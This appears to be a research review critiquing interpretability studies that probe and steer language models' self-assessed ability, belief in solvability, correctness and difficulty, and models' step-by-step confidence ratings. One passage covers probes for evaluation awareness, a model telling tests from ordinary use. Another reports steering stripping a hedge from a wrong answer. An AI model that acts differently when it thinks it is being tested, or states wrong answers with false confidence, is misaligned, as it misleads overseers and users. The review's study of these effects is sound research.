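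Self-correction changed more consistently, falling at each step from α = −1 to α = +1 in both models, by 37% overall in the smaller and 27% in the larger. This might be a real effect, since a model pushed towards an expert's manner could well go back over its work less often. But a single reply that repeatedly doubles back can contribute many self-corrections, and the paper doesn't report how much the number varied between replies. In Qwen3-0.6B, which was tested on 200 questions, neither hedging nor self-correction fell. Li and colleagues attribute this to the weaker probe in that model.

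Even a reliable fall wouldn't show whether the signals had become more informative, because the averages combine right and wrong answers. At α = +1, Qwen3-14B got nine of its 16 questions wrong and used three hedging words in total, so at least six of the wrong replies contained none. At α = 0, it got ten wrong and used seven hedging words. These totals don't show whether steering made confident errors more or less common.

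### The rise from 25% to 44%

In the headline result, Qwen3-14B got 25% of questions right when Li and colleagues steered it towards low capability and 44% when they steered it towards high capability. Without steering, it got 38% right. On 16 questions, these figures correspond to 4, 7 and 6 correct answers, so steering upwards gained only one question over no steering. Most of the reported rise comes from the two questions the model lost when steered downwards.

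Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. For 4 out of 16 against 7 out of 16, this is about 0.46.

If the same 16 questions were used at every α, a paired comparison would be more sensitive, because each question would serve as its own control. In the most favourable case, three questions changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong. Even this would be weak evidence, because if changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way with probability 2 × (½)³ = 0.25.

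Results from the other models don't show that steering improves accuracy. In Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy rose from 14% to 17% on 200 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Qwen3-30B, it fell from 14 correct answers to 13. A separate experiment that steered a model's belief that a problem is solvable found no gain in accuracy either. Li and colleagues also highlight an improvement from 81% to 88% when they steered Qwen3-30B towards brief answers, but this is a difference of one correct answer out of 16. The answers became 28% shorter, which is a more substantial change, though it was measured on the same 16 questions.

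Another reason to doubt that the headline figures measure reasoning is that Qwen3-14B's replies may have been cut short. Its unsteered accuracy was 38%, surprisingly low beside Qwen3-30B's 81% to 94%. Li and colleagues mention that an earlier run of Qwen3-30B, with a limit of 256 tokens per reply, had produced an artefact, so they repeated it with a limit of 4,096. They don't give the limit for Qwen3-14B, but its replies averaged between 147 and 158 words in every condition, which is about what 256 tokens of mathematical text could hold. Without steering, only a quarter of its replies had the final answer in a box, the usual format in mathematics, compared with 81% for Qwen3-30B.

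Many of the smaller model's replies were therefore probably cut off. Accuracy would depend partly on how soon the model reached an answer. A vector that reduced self-correction could raise the score by letting one or two more replies finish in time, without improving the model's mathematics or changing any view it has of its ability. Rerunning the test with a longer reply limit and a few hundred questions would settle this with little effort.

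### A probe for framing and a probe for competence

Even if the steering effect were reliable, it would be unclear what the vector represents, because the probe learned to identify a prefix rather than to predict success. A probe that labelled each "expert" prompt as high capability would score 100% even if Qwen3-14B failed every question.

A difference of means makes the contrast easiest to see, although Li and colleagues used probe weights. Their labels correspond to

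v_framing = mean(h | expert prefix) − mean(h | "small model" prefix),

whereas a direction for competence would be

v_competence = mean(h | answered correctly) − mean(h | answered incorrectly).

In the framing design, every question appears once with each prefix, so a question's topic and difficulty can't predict its label. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the prefix. But a model's chance of success varies between questions mostly because of topic and difficulty, so the pairing removes the differences that a competence probe has to detect.

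Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used the second formula. They recorded activations at the end of each question, before the model answered, and compared the average for questions it got right with the average for those it got wrong. Across six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the resulting direction predicted success on new trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the same trivia direction reached only 0.50 to 0.60. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) nevertheless showed that success in mathematics can be decoded, using probes trained on models' actual results in mathematics and coding. These probes measured a difficulty specific to each model, which differed systematically from human judgments of difficulty.

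The two kinds of probe also work at different layers. In the trivia study, predictions of success were poor in early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. The prefix probe for self-assessed capability reached 90% accuracy at the first layer of Qwen3-30B, and in Qwen3-14B it peaked within the first few of 40 layers. At the first layer, very little computation has been done on a mathematics problem, but the activations can already carry information about which words were in the prompt. This difference would be expected if the prefix probe mainly detects wording, though the comparison isn't conclusive because it involves different models and tasks.

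A probe trained on labels of a model's success may not have found self-knowledge. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained classifiers that saw only a separate model's numerical summary of the question's text. For five of the six models, these classifiers predicted success on new trivia questions better than the activthe probes trained on activations did, though the activation probes did better on most of the other datasets. Directions trained on different small datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, which the study takes as a sign that some had captured cues specific to a dataset. A competence probe can therefore pick up features of the question instead of self-knowledge, although its accuracy still depends on whether the model succeeds.

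A third option is to label activations by the model's own uncertainty. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* does this using the spread of probability over possible answers. This spread is closer to something the model could monitor than a prefix or a grader's mark is.

A probe can detect something other than its intended target, as happened in a study of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as one group and chat requests as the other. The probe classified the benchmark questions almost perfectly, but it had learned to recognise their layout. When Devbunova had another model rewrite chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems,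 the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It labelled none of a set of conversational test prompts as tests.

When Devbunova trained the probe on all four groups, so that layout no longer predicted the label, the error rate on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2% and the probe identified every conversational test prompt. These results may still overstate what the probe learned, because the test prompts and the chat requests came from different datasets, and it could have learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from.

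Li and colleagues avoid the layout problem by using the same question in both halves of each pair. But the wording of the prefix still matches the label perfectly, so the training data can't separate the words "mathematical expert" from a high estimate of ability. The two prefixes also assign the model different roles, and only the first describes the task as straightforward. A model told to play an expert would write longer and more formal solutions whether or not it had revised any estimate of its chances.

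Researchers could test whether the probe tracks self-assessed capability or only the wording of the prefixes. They could replace the prefixes with a list of the model's past results, without adjectives, and see whether the probe still gives the right label. They could also mention an expert who isn't the model ("A mathematical expert wrote this problem") and check that the probe stays neutral. Most usefully, they could run the probe on questions without a prefix and measure whether its score is higher on those the model goes on to solve. If so, the prefix would be acting on something the model also uses to register difficulty, and the name "self-assessed capability" would be much better justified. Researchers could then ask the steered model to forecast its performance, or give it the option to delegate, to see whether the direction affects its self-assessments.

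### Three arguments that the states are real

Li and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection, that the probes might have learned shortcuts tied to the training tasks. They call this the adapter hypothesis and give three main replies.

Li and colleagues' first argument is that the probes transfer to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions unrelated to the mathematics problems in GSM8K. On SimpleQA, the probe for self-assessed capability was 53% accurate in Qwen3-0.6B, 97% in Qwen3-14B, 81% in Qwen3-30B, and 75% in both Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Scout. Guessing would give 50%. They argue that a probe that had learned only the format of GSM8K could not transfer in this way.

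But the new questions had the same prefixes as the training questions, so a probe that recognises the words of the prefix should transfer well. The probe could not plausibly have relied on the format of GSM8K, since both halves of every training pair shared it. The result shows that the probe can detect the prefix in front of an unfamiliar question, including a trivia question where being "a mathematical expert" doesn't help.

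The transfer test also looks small. SimpleQA has 4,320 questions, but the accuracies for the three smaller models all match a whole number of correct answers out of 32, and those for the two larger models are all multiples of 25%. This suggests that the test used about 32 prompts per direction for the smaller models and perhaps only four for the larger ones. Li and colleagues report an average of 81% for the Qwen family, which matches the average for the three smaller models. Including Qwen3-235B lowers it to 79%.

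Research on evaluation awareness has used stricter tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also built its direction from pairs of framings (16 in total), but tested it on four separate datasets. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with random directions and with simple classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. A comparison with random directions would be especially useful for the steering results of Li and colleagues, because a small push in any direction can change one word of a reply and so alter everything after it.

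Li and colleagues' second reply is that the six probe directions are nearly at right angles. The directions' cosine similarities average less than 0.06 in absolute value and never exceed 0.25, which Li and colleagues take as proof that the six states are independent. As with Miao and Ungar's probes, we should expect such angles by default, and they don't imply that the scores are unrelated. Some of the six directions also come from different layers, which makes a small angle between them even less likely. Probes that detected only the different wording of the six prefixes would pass this test just as easily.

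The differences of means give a less clear result, since a single component accounts for 68% to 97% of the variation among the six, depending on the model. Li and colleagues interpret this component as a shared signal that someone has modified the prompt, and argue that the trained probes find the specific directions within it. But both prompts in each pair carry a prefix, so subtracting one group's mean from the other's should cancel such a signal. The component may instead reflect one difference that is much longer than the rest. Under either explanation, it doesn't support the claim that there are six separate states.

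The third reply is joint steering. Li and colleagues added all six vectors at once while the models answered 16 SimpleQA questions, then checked whether each of the six composite scores rose. Five rose in Qwen3-30B, and Li and colleagues conclude that the six states can be controlled in parallel. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more of the six would rise 11% of the time. Across all five models, the paper reports that 16 of the 30 scores rose, compared with 15 expected by chance.

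The scores aren't independent measurements either, because one change in style can move several of them. Headers and LaTeX raise the scores for both evaluation awareness and self-assessed capability, while a shorter reply raises two scores and lowers two others. The self-assessed capability vector also behaved differently alone than when combined with the other vectors. In Qwen3-14B, its score rose by 0.29 when it was the only vector and fell by 0.01 when all six were present. In Qwen3-30B, it fell by 0.14 alone and rose by 0.20 in the joint test. Some discrepancy is natural because the two experiments used different questions and different ranges of α, but independent controls should agree more closely than this.

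Li and colleagues illustrate joint steering with Qwen3-30B's replies to two questions. Asked what year the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin won a programming-languages award, the unsteered model writes 739 words, suggesting 2001 but saying it isn't sure. With steering, it answers 2001 in 53 words, without a hedge. On a question about the artist Monir Shahroudy Farmanfarmaian and the Venice Biennale, steering likewise changes a hedged 757-word reply to an unhedged answer of 2013 in 48 words. These two examples aren't typical. Average length fell by only 33 words across the 16 questions, so the other 14 replies must have become about 62 words longer on average.

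The paper describes the change as a gain in directness and structure, and scores style but doesn't report accuracy. Both steered answers are wrong. Plotkin won the award in 2010, and Farmanfarmaian won her Biennale medal in 1958. In Plotkin's case, the unsteered model arrived at the same wrong year but warned that it might be mistaken, and steering removed that warning.

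## Steering the belief that a problem is solvable

A direction built from a model's results is more likely to represent the model's estimate of its own ability than one built from prompt prefixes. Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, built such a direction and steered with it. The score on their probe rose from near 0 to near 1, but accuracy hardly changed in mathematics, logic, coding or planning. They conclude that a model's belief about whether it can solve a problem plays no part in solving it. By "belief" they mean only an internal state, present before the model starts writing, from which a linear probe can predict success.

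### Solved and unsolved problems

Sanyal and colleagues labelled 3,000 mathematics problems by whether the model solved them without worked examples. To keep the probe from relying on superficial features, they removed questions with telltale formats such as true-or-false, balanced the topics across the two groups, and matched the prompt lengths. This left 423 solved and 423 unsolved problems, which averaged 83.2 and 83.1 tokens respectively.

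The experiments covered Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, but the paper describes only one set of 846 problems. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to solve the same ones. If the labels came from a single model, the probes for the other two were predicting another model's success.

The filters also can't remove differences in difficulty, since difficulty is the main reason a model fails. The solved examples in the paper are mostly routine exercises, such as mixing two alcohol solutions, while the unsolved ones include competition-style questions, such as finding all positive integers *m* and *n* with *m*³ − *n*³ = 999. A probe could learn to recognise that style. In the trivia study of the previous section, classifiers given only the question's text often predicted success as well as probes on activations. Sanyal and colleagues report no such comparison.

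Sanyal and colleagues' linear probe was right 54% of the time a tenth of the way through the prompt, 65% halfway through and 74.4% at the last token, compared with 50% for guessing. Three non-linear classifiers scored about the same, between 74.6% and 75.2%, from which they infer that the signal is linear. But with at most 846 examples and thousands of coordinates in each activation, a flexible classifier had little chance of learning a more complicated pattern.

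They make the stronger claim that solved and unsolved problems occupy separate regions of activation space, and support it with two-dimensional plots in which the groups form distinct clusters. But the non-linear classifiers got a quarter of the problems wrong. If the groups were as distinct in the original space as they are in the plots, the classifiers should have sorted nearly every problem correctly.

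The paper's other evidence comes from centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same examples. Within each group, similarity was high along the diagonal of the chart, but the diagonal compares each layer with itself, so it equals 1 by definition. Similarity between the groups was near zero. However, the groups contain different problems with no natural way to pair them, so we would expect a low value even if the model represented both groups in the same way.

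### A flipped score and unchanged accuracy

To steer the model, Sanyal and colleagues added the probe's weights *w*, multiplied by α, to the activation at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where the probe was most accurate. They first pushed towards "solved" on held-out problems that the model had failed and that the probe scored low. For the reverse test, they pushed towards "unsolved" on problems that the model could solve. The score in the table is the probe's estimated probability that the model will succeed.

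| Problems | Push towards | Score, before | Score, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics (Math-Hard) | Solved | 0.04 | 0.97 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Logic puzzles | Solved | 0.11 | 0.95 | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| Coding | Solved | 0.08 | 0.96 | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Planning | Solved | 0.15 | 0.94 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Hard mathematics (Math-Hard) | Unsolved | 0.94 | 0.05 | 91.3% | 91.2% |
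| Logic puzzles | Unsolved | 0.91 | 0.08 | 89.5% | 89.7% |
| Coding | Unsolved | 0.95 | 0.06 | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Planning | Unsolved | 0.89 | 0.11 | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The upward test's null result on failed problems is unsurprising, because a model that lacks the skill for a problem won't acquire it by becoming more confident. The reverse test matters more because accuracy could have fallen by some 90 points but didn't. However, the model found these problems easy, and doubt might do little harm there. A change in belief would most plausibly affect accuracy on borderline problems, which the model solves only on some attempts. Choosing problems at the two extremes leaves most of those out.

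The eight differences in accuracy are smaller than expected even if steering had no effect. Their p-values run from 0.913 to 0.991. When there is no effect, p-values normally spread evenly between 0 and 1, so eight independent tests would all exceed 0.91 less than once in a hundred million times. The model may have given almost the same answers with and without steering, while the test treated the two runs as if they used different problems. If so, the steering may have been too weak to change much of what the model wrote.

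Sanyal and colleagues don't report the number of test problems, the value of α, or which of the three models produced these results. They also don't compare their vector with a random one of the same length.

### Why the score had to rise

Sanyal and colleagues treat the jump from 0.04 to 0.97 as proof that they controlled the model's belief. But adding a probe's own weights to an activation always raises that probe's score. The probe turns *w·h + b* into a probability, and after steering this quantity becomes

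w · (h + αw) + b = (w · h + b) + α‖w‖².

The increase, α‖w‖², is positive for any positive α and doesn't depend on *h*, so it would be the same if *h* were a list of random numbers. If the researchers read the score where they added the vector, as seems likely, the flip follows from the arithmetic and gives no information about the model.

The size of the push can't be inferred from the size of the flip either. Moving the probe's probability from 0.04 to 0.97 raises its log-odds from about −3.2 to about 3.5, so α‖w‖² must have been roughly 6.7. The added vector has length α‖w‖, which is 6.7 divided by ‖w‖. That is 6.7 if the weight vector has length 1, but only 0.67 if it has length 10. A push that flips the probe may therefore be too small to affect later layers.

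An independent check would measure the change in a way that the arithmetic doesn't guarantee. The researchers could have asked the steered model to forecast its success, offered it the chance to delegate the problem, or trained a second probe in a later layer to see whether the change persisted there. Without such a check, the null result could mean either that the model's belief changed without affecting its problem-solving or that its belief never changed.

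The location of the steering makes the second explanation more plausible. Sanyal and colleagues changed the activation at one token in one layer. As the model writes its solution, it can still draw on the unaltered tokens of the question, and the altered activation reaches later tokens only through attention in the layers above. Steering at the end of the prompt can have a large effect on a decision that follows immediately, as when it more than doubled how often Gemma 3 27B abstained. A solution that runs to hundreds of tokens gives the model far more opportunity to recover from the change.

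Measuring only accuracy can also miss other effects of a belief. People who expect to fail at a problem may still be able to solve it, but they might decline to try, check their work more often or present the answer more cautiously. Sanyal and colleagues call the belief a "passive observer", but they didn't measure hedging, self-correction, stated confidence or the length of the solution.

### The geometry of assessment and execution

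To explain the null result, Sanyal and colleagues compare how many dimensions the activations use before and during a solution. Their measure is the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one principal component, a direction chosen to capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. If all the variances are equal, the ratio is the number of components, and if a few dominate, it is much lower:

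- Variances 1, 1, 1, 1: PR = 4² / 4 = 4
- Variances 7, 1, 1, 1: PR = 10² / 52 ≈ 1.9

At the end of the prompt (the "assessment" stage), the ratio was 33.6 for the "confident" group and 44.4 for the "unconfident" group. During the written reasoning (the "execution" stage), it was 16.0 for successful solutions and 17.9 for failed ones. The assessment ratios are therefore 1.9 to 2.8 times the execution ratios, though Sanyal and colleagues describe the difference as an order of magnitude.

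They argue that a small push in the large space where the model assesses a problem can't change which narrow path the model follows when carrying out a solution. They compare this to having two brains, one that judges the problem and one that carries out the solution.

A difference in dimension doesn't by itself explain why steering fails. Suppose the activations *h* vary in 100 dimensions and the next step of the computation depends on a single number, *y = a·h*. Adding *αv* changes *y* by *α(a·v)*. This change depends on the length of *αv* and how well *v* lines up with *a*, the direction that the later computation uses, but not on the number of dimensions. A model always reduces activations with thousands of coordinates to the choice of one token, and steering often changes that choice. Sanyal and colleagues would need to measure whether the reasoning depends on their direction, which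 the participation ratio doesn't do.

The ratio also depends on which activations are used to calculate it. The assessment activations come from the ends of hundreds of different questions, while the execution activations come from solutions, where a model reuses the same phrases and layouts. Reasoning tokens could therefore vary in fewer dimensions because the writing is repetitive, whether or not a separate system produces it.

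Sanyal and colleagues also measured how well the activations at each token fit the assessment space and the execution space. At the first token of the solution, the fit to the assessment space dropped sharply and the fit to the execution space rose to nearly 1. They present this as a collapse from one system into the other. But they had built the assessment space from prompt activations and the execution space from reasoning activations, so each should fit its own phase best, and a similar switch could appear at any change from one kind of text to another.

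### Correctness directions during reasoning

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) avoid several of these problems in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a four-layer model from scratch on a numbers puzzle called Countdown. The model has only 3 million parameters, so testing many interventions took little compute. It receives six numbers and has to combine some of them to reach a target. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, it can reach 425 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. If it multiplies 6 by 75 instead, it can no longer reach the target and has to write a special token, BACK, to restore the earlier numbers. After training, it solved 71% of new puzzles.

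Nwadike and colleagues labelled activations by whether the model could still reach the target from its current numbers without going back, and separately by whether its final answer would be right. Early in a solution, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right better than chance, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The late predictions are less useful for steering because the model has already written most of its answer.

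The researchers steered with probe weights, differences of means, and vectors that they optimised directly to make right answers more probable. They tried these in several parts of the model, at many points in the solution and at different strengths. Without steering, the model would get about 74 of the 256 puzzles in a typical test wrong, and the most successful attempts corrected five of them.

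| Vector | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 5 | 4 |
| Directly optimised | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all 22 attention heads | 3 | 7 |

Even a five-to-three split could easily be due to chance. If steering were as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one, eight changes would split at least that unevenly 73% of the time. Steering at more points changed more answers, mostly for the worse, and reversing the vector didn't reliably reverse its effect.

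Unlike the solvability experiment, this one shows that the interventions changed the model's behaviour. They affected how long its solutions were, how often it backtracked, and whether its final expression was well formed. So the lack of improvement can't be because the interventions were too weak to have any effect.

The null result for the directly optimised vectors is the most informative, because that method isn't limited to directions that detect correctness. However, Nwadike and colleagues optimised each vector to make the right answer more probable after a solution the model had already written, whereas in the test the steered model wrote a new solution. They may also have chosen a poor steering strength, because they compared strengths on only 16 puzzles per setting, which is too few to find the best strength when steering corrects about 2% of answers.

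A more general reason for the failure may be that a fixed vector adds the same thing to every problem. If one puzzle requires multiplying 10 by 50 and another requires a different step, no single vector can supply both. It can only change general behavior, such as how long the model searches or how it lays out its work, so it would improve accuracy only if that behavior were causing errors.

### A direction for difficulty

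In one case, steering does seem to have corrected a flaw in a model's behaviour. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes to predict how hard people find competition mathematics problems. They used a probe's weights to steer Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while it answered 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of difficulty. Steering towards "hard" lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except at the weakest setting, where accuracy on hard problems rose.

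In one of Lugoloobi and Russell's examples, the unsteered model repeats a single word until it reaches the length limit. With the strongest push towards "easy", it writes a solution that includes code and gives the right answer, 64. Across most questions, that push made replies shorter and added more code. The gain therefore seems to come largely from preventing breakdowns like the repeated word, rather than from the model better judging what it can solve. They steered only this model and acknowledge that the effect may be specific to it. They also report no comparison with a random vector, so it is unclear whether the push had to be towards "easy".

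Their labels measure difficulty for humans, not the model's own chance of success. They also trained probes on difficulty scores derived from language models' results, but these probes worked less well. Across 60 models, the best rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.58 for the model-derived scores and 0.88 for the human ones. The two kinds of score came from different sets of questions, and the model-derived scores reflect how language models in general performed, so the comparison doesn't show that a model represents difficulty for humans better than difficulty for itself.

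### Whether steering self-belief changes accuracy

Li and colleagues reported that steering self-rated ability raised accuracy, which appears to contradict the solvability result, but upward steering produced only one more correct answer than no steering. Other vectors in the same study moved accuracy by similar amounts. Steering Qwen3-14B towards believing it was taking a test lowered its score from six correct answers to five. In the smallest model, a brevity vector raised accuracy from 16% to 18% whether Li and colleagues steered towards shorter or longer answers.

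| Study | What the labels record | Where the push goes | Problems tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and colleagues | Whether the model solved the problem | Last token of the prompt | Ones the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves | No change |
| Nwadike and colleagues | Whether the target is reachable, or the final answer right | One or more points in the solution | A mixture, 71% solved | No consistent gain |
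| Lugoloobi and Russell | How hard people find the problem | While the model writes | 500 of varied difficulty | Higher towards "easy" |
| Li and colleagues | Which prefix the prompt has | While the model writes | 16 school problems | 4, 6 and 7 right from low to high |

Li and colleagues' small sample is enough to explain why their result differs from that of the solvability experiment. If a larger test confirmed their gain, the most natural explanation would be that the two vectors were built from different labels. Their vector probably represents a writing style, which can itself change the score, whereas a vector that separates solved from unsolved problems is more likely to represent features of the problems.

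The position of the steering could matter too, because steering that continues while the model writes has more chances to affect the solution than steering at one token. Repeated steering can't be sufficient, though, since it didn't help the Countdown model. An effect may also have been missed in the solvability experiment because it left out most of the borderline problems, where a small change in approach could decide the outcome.

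To separate these explanations, researchers could take problems that one model solves on about half of its attempts. They could steer the model with both kinds of vector, at the same tokens and with the same length, and with random vectors for comparison. They would also need to ask the steered model for a forecast. If the forecast rose and accuracy stayed the same, that would be good evidence for Sanyal and colleagues' claim. If neither changed, the steering would not have changed the model's belief.

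## Noticing an error while reasoning, and responding to inserted doubt

Early studies of self-correction prompted a model to answer a question, review its answer and answer again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that this made models less accurate. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They asked five models to name the first wrong step in solutions written by Google's PaLM 2, and the best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. When they told PaLM 2 where its mistake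 was and had it continue from there, it fixed 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Continuing from a random step fixed 5% to 22%, so only part of the gain came from knowing the location.

Training can make a model's second attempt more accurate than its first. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on pairs of attempts, with a bonus when the second improved on the first. Before this training, the model's second attempt on MATH changed 4.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong, a net loss of 11.2 points. After training, those figures were 5.8% and 1.4%, a net gain of 4.4 points. Of the 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from leaving right answers alone. The trained model still revised its answers, and the share of wrong first answers it corrected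 rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, often reconsider earlier steps without being asked. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. Fourteen models without such training were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own text than when it was in the user's message. For reasoning models, the difference was small or absent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the difference by 89.3% in the other models. Tsui attributes the difference between the two kinds of model to training data. A typical example in ordinary fine-tuning sets contains no words like "Wait" or "However", while a typical example in two large sets written by reasoning models contains 30 in one set and 170 in the other.

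Inserted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected mistakes to them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Reasoning models also seem to gain little from checking a finished answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that they rarely change their first candidate answer when they reflect on it. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), such checks led DeepSeek-R1 to correct five failed answers, all by changing the format. QwQ corrected none and made three correct answers wrong.

 

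### Confidence at the first wrong step

Some agent designs ask a model to rate its confidence after each step and backtrack when the rating falls. This works only if the rating falls when the model makes an error and a low rating leads to a repair. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested these two conditions separately on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 (14.7B parameters).

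The models made 15,200 attempts at problems from GSM8K and MATH, eight per problem. After each step they wrote two tags, giving the chance that this step was correct and the chance that every step so far was correct (the "on-track" rating). Theron kept the problems that a model solved on 15% to 85% of its usable attempts, so that a failure didn't just mean the problem was too hard for the model. Claude Opus 5.5 then acted as judge. It saw the reference solution but not the ratings, and located a first wrong step in 2,017 attempts.

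The judge is fairly reliable. On solutions that people had labelled, it found the exact step containing the error in 85 of 100 flawed ones and passed 97 of 100 sound ones. Theron also checked 30 attempts by hand and agreed with the judge on 28. All 30 came from Qwen and Llama and had wrong final answers, so this check doesn't cover the other two models or the attempts that the judge passed as sound. If the judge placed an error one step too early or too late, that is unlikely to have hidden a fall in confidence, because ratings were about as high on the neighbouring steps.

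At the first wrong step, the models' average on-track ratings ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. The rating fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors, 1.6% of Qwen's, 0.8% of Mistral's and none of Phi-4's. Llama's rating also fell that far at 4.1% of comparable correct steps.

Theron counts every step from the first error onwards as wrong, so late steps are wrong more often than early ones, and a step's number alone separates wrong steps from right ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. A model that lowered its rating by one point per step, whatever it had written, would score just as well without noticing any errors. Theron therefore compared only steps with the same number, such as third steps with other third steps. On this measure, the AUROC of the on-track rating ranged from 0.500 for Phi-4, which was no better than chance because it rated nearly every step 100%, to 0.561 for Llama,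 whose ratings were slightly informative.

In their on-track ratings, the models also mostly repeated their rating for the latest step instead of combining the uncertainty from all the steps so far. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is 77%.

The lowest on-track rating in an entire attempt also barely predicted a wrong solution, with an AUROC of 0.508 to 0.550. This measure includes ratings from later in the attempt. Those written immediately after a mistake may come too early, since a mistake often shows only when a later step produces something absurd.

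### Why the ratings miss errors

Theron offers three explanations. A model may be inclined to keep affirming a step it has written, it may be unable to judge the step, or it may register uncertainty internally but fail to express it as a percentage. The tag format makes the third explanation plausible, because a model that has written "95%" several times can easily keep copying it. The format was also hard enough to follow that 7% to 17% of attempts broke it, and Theron discarded those attempts.

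Probes give some support to the idea that models have uncertainty they don't express. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on activations separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.95, while stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 on correct solutions and 4.55 on incorrect ones. However, the probe already reached 0.79 at the first step, before any error appeared in the text. That early signal can't be a reaction to the error, and may simply reflect how hard the problem is.

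*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) avoids this difficulty by inserting errors at known places. Its probes detected these errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but didn't predict whether an error would reach the final answer. An inserted error may also differ from the model's own writing in ways unrelated to the mathematics, and a probe could detect those differences instead.

A direct test would be to show the model its own unfinished solution in a new session, without the ratings, and ask whether the last step is right. If the model could tell, its problem would be with judging steps while writing the solution. Theron suggests this test but didn't run it.

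### Doubt after wrong steps and right ones

To test the response to doubt, Theron cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced both of the model's ratings with 95%, 50% or 10%, and had the model continue eight times from each version. Each model had 80 such solutions, except Phi-4, which had 25. Theron did the same with ratings of 95% and 10% after correct steps at similar depths in sound solutions. In half of the runs, Theron also instructed the model to re-examine earlier steps if the on-track rating was below 50%.

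The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer. The last column is the break-even precision, which the next part explains.

| Model | Instruction | Wrong step, 95% tag | Wrong step, 10% tag | Right step, 95% tag | Right step, 10% tag | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 23.0 | 38.0 | 89.8 | 84.0 | 27.7 |
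| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 16.6 | 32.5 | 76.2 | 53.4 | 58.9 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 67.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 6.9 | 9.4 | 69.3 | 58.3 | 81.4 |
| Phi-4 | No | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 3.5 | 38.5 | 90.3 | 81.2 | 20.5 |

Without the instruction, models corrected the error 3.7 to 22.5 points more often with a 10% tag at the error than with a 95% tag. The two tags have the same form, so the number must have made the difference. The runs with the instruction are weaker evidence of this because the prompt told the models what to do with a low rating.

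However, a 95% tag isn't a neutral baseline for every model. Phi-4's own ratings are normally almost 100%, and when Theron replaced them with 95%, the share of continuations containing words such as "wait" or "recalculate" rose from 0.5% to 20.5%. Compared with the models' own ratings, the 10% tag raised the correction rate by 6.1 percentage points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama, 1.8 for Mistral and 21.5 for Phi-4.

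After correct steps, the same doubt cut solve rates by up to 22.8 points, with the largest drop for Llama with the instruction. A model can respond to a low number without judging the step, because in ordinary text a statement of doubt often precedes a correction. With the 10% tag and the instruction, Llama used backtracking words in 92.3% of continuations after wrong steps and 91.7% after correct ones. Phi-4 used them in 83.5% of continuations in both cases.

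Llama may backtrack more selectively when nobody inserts doubt. With the 95% tag and the instruction, it used backtracking words in 49.1% of continuations after wrong steps, whereas Theron reports a rate of at most 4.5% after right steps for any model. If the two rates are comparable, Llama backtracks more often after its own mistakes, perhaps when a later result looks impossible. Its ratings hardly reflect this difference, and a 10% tag obscures it.

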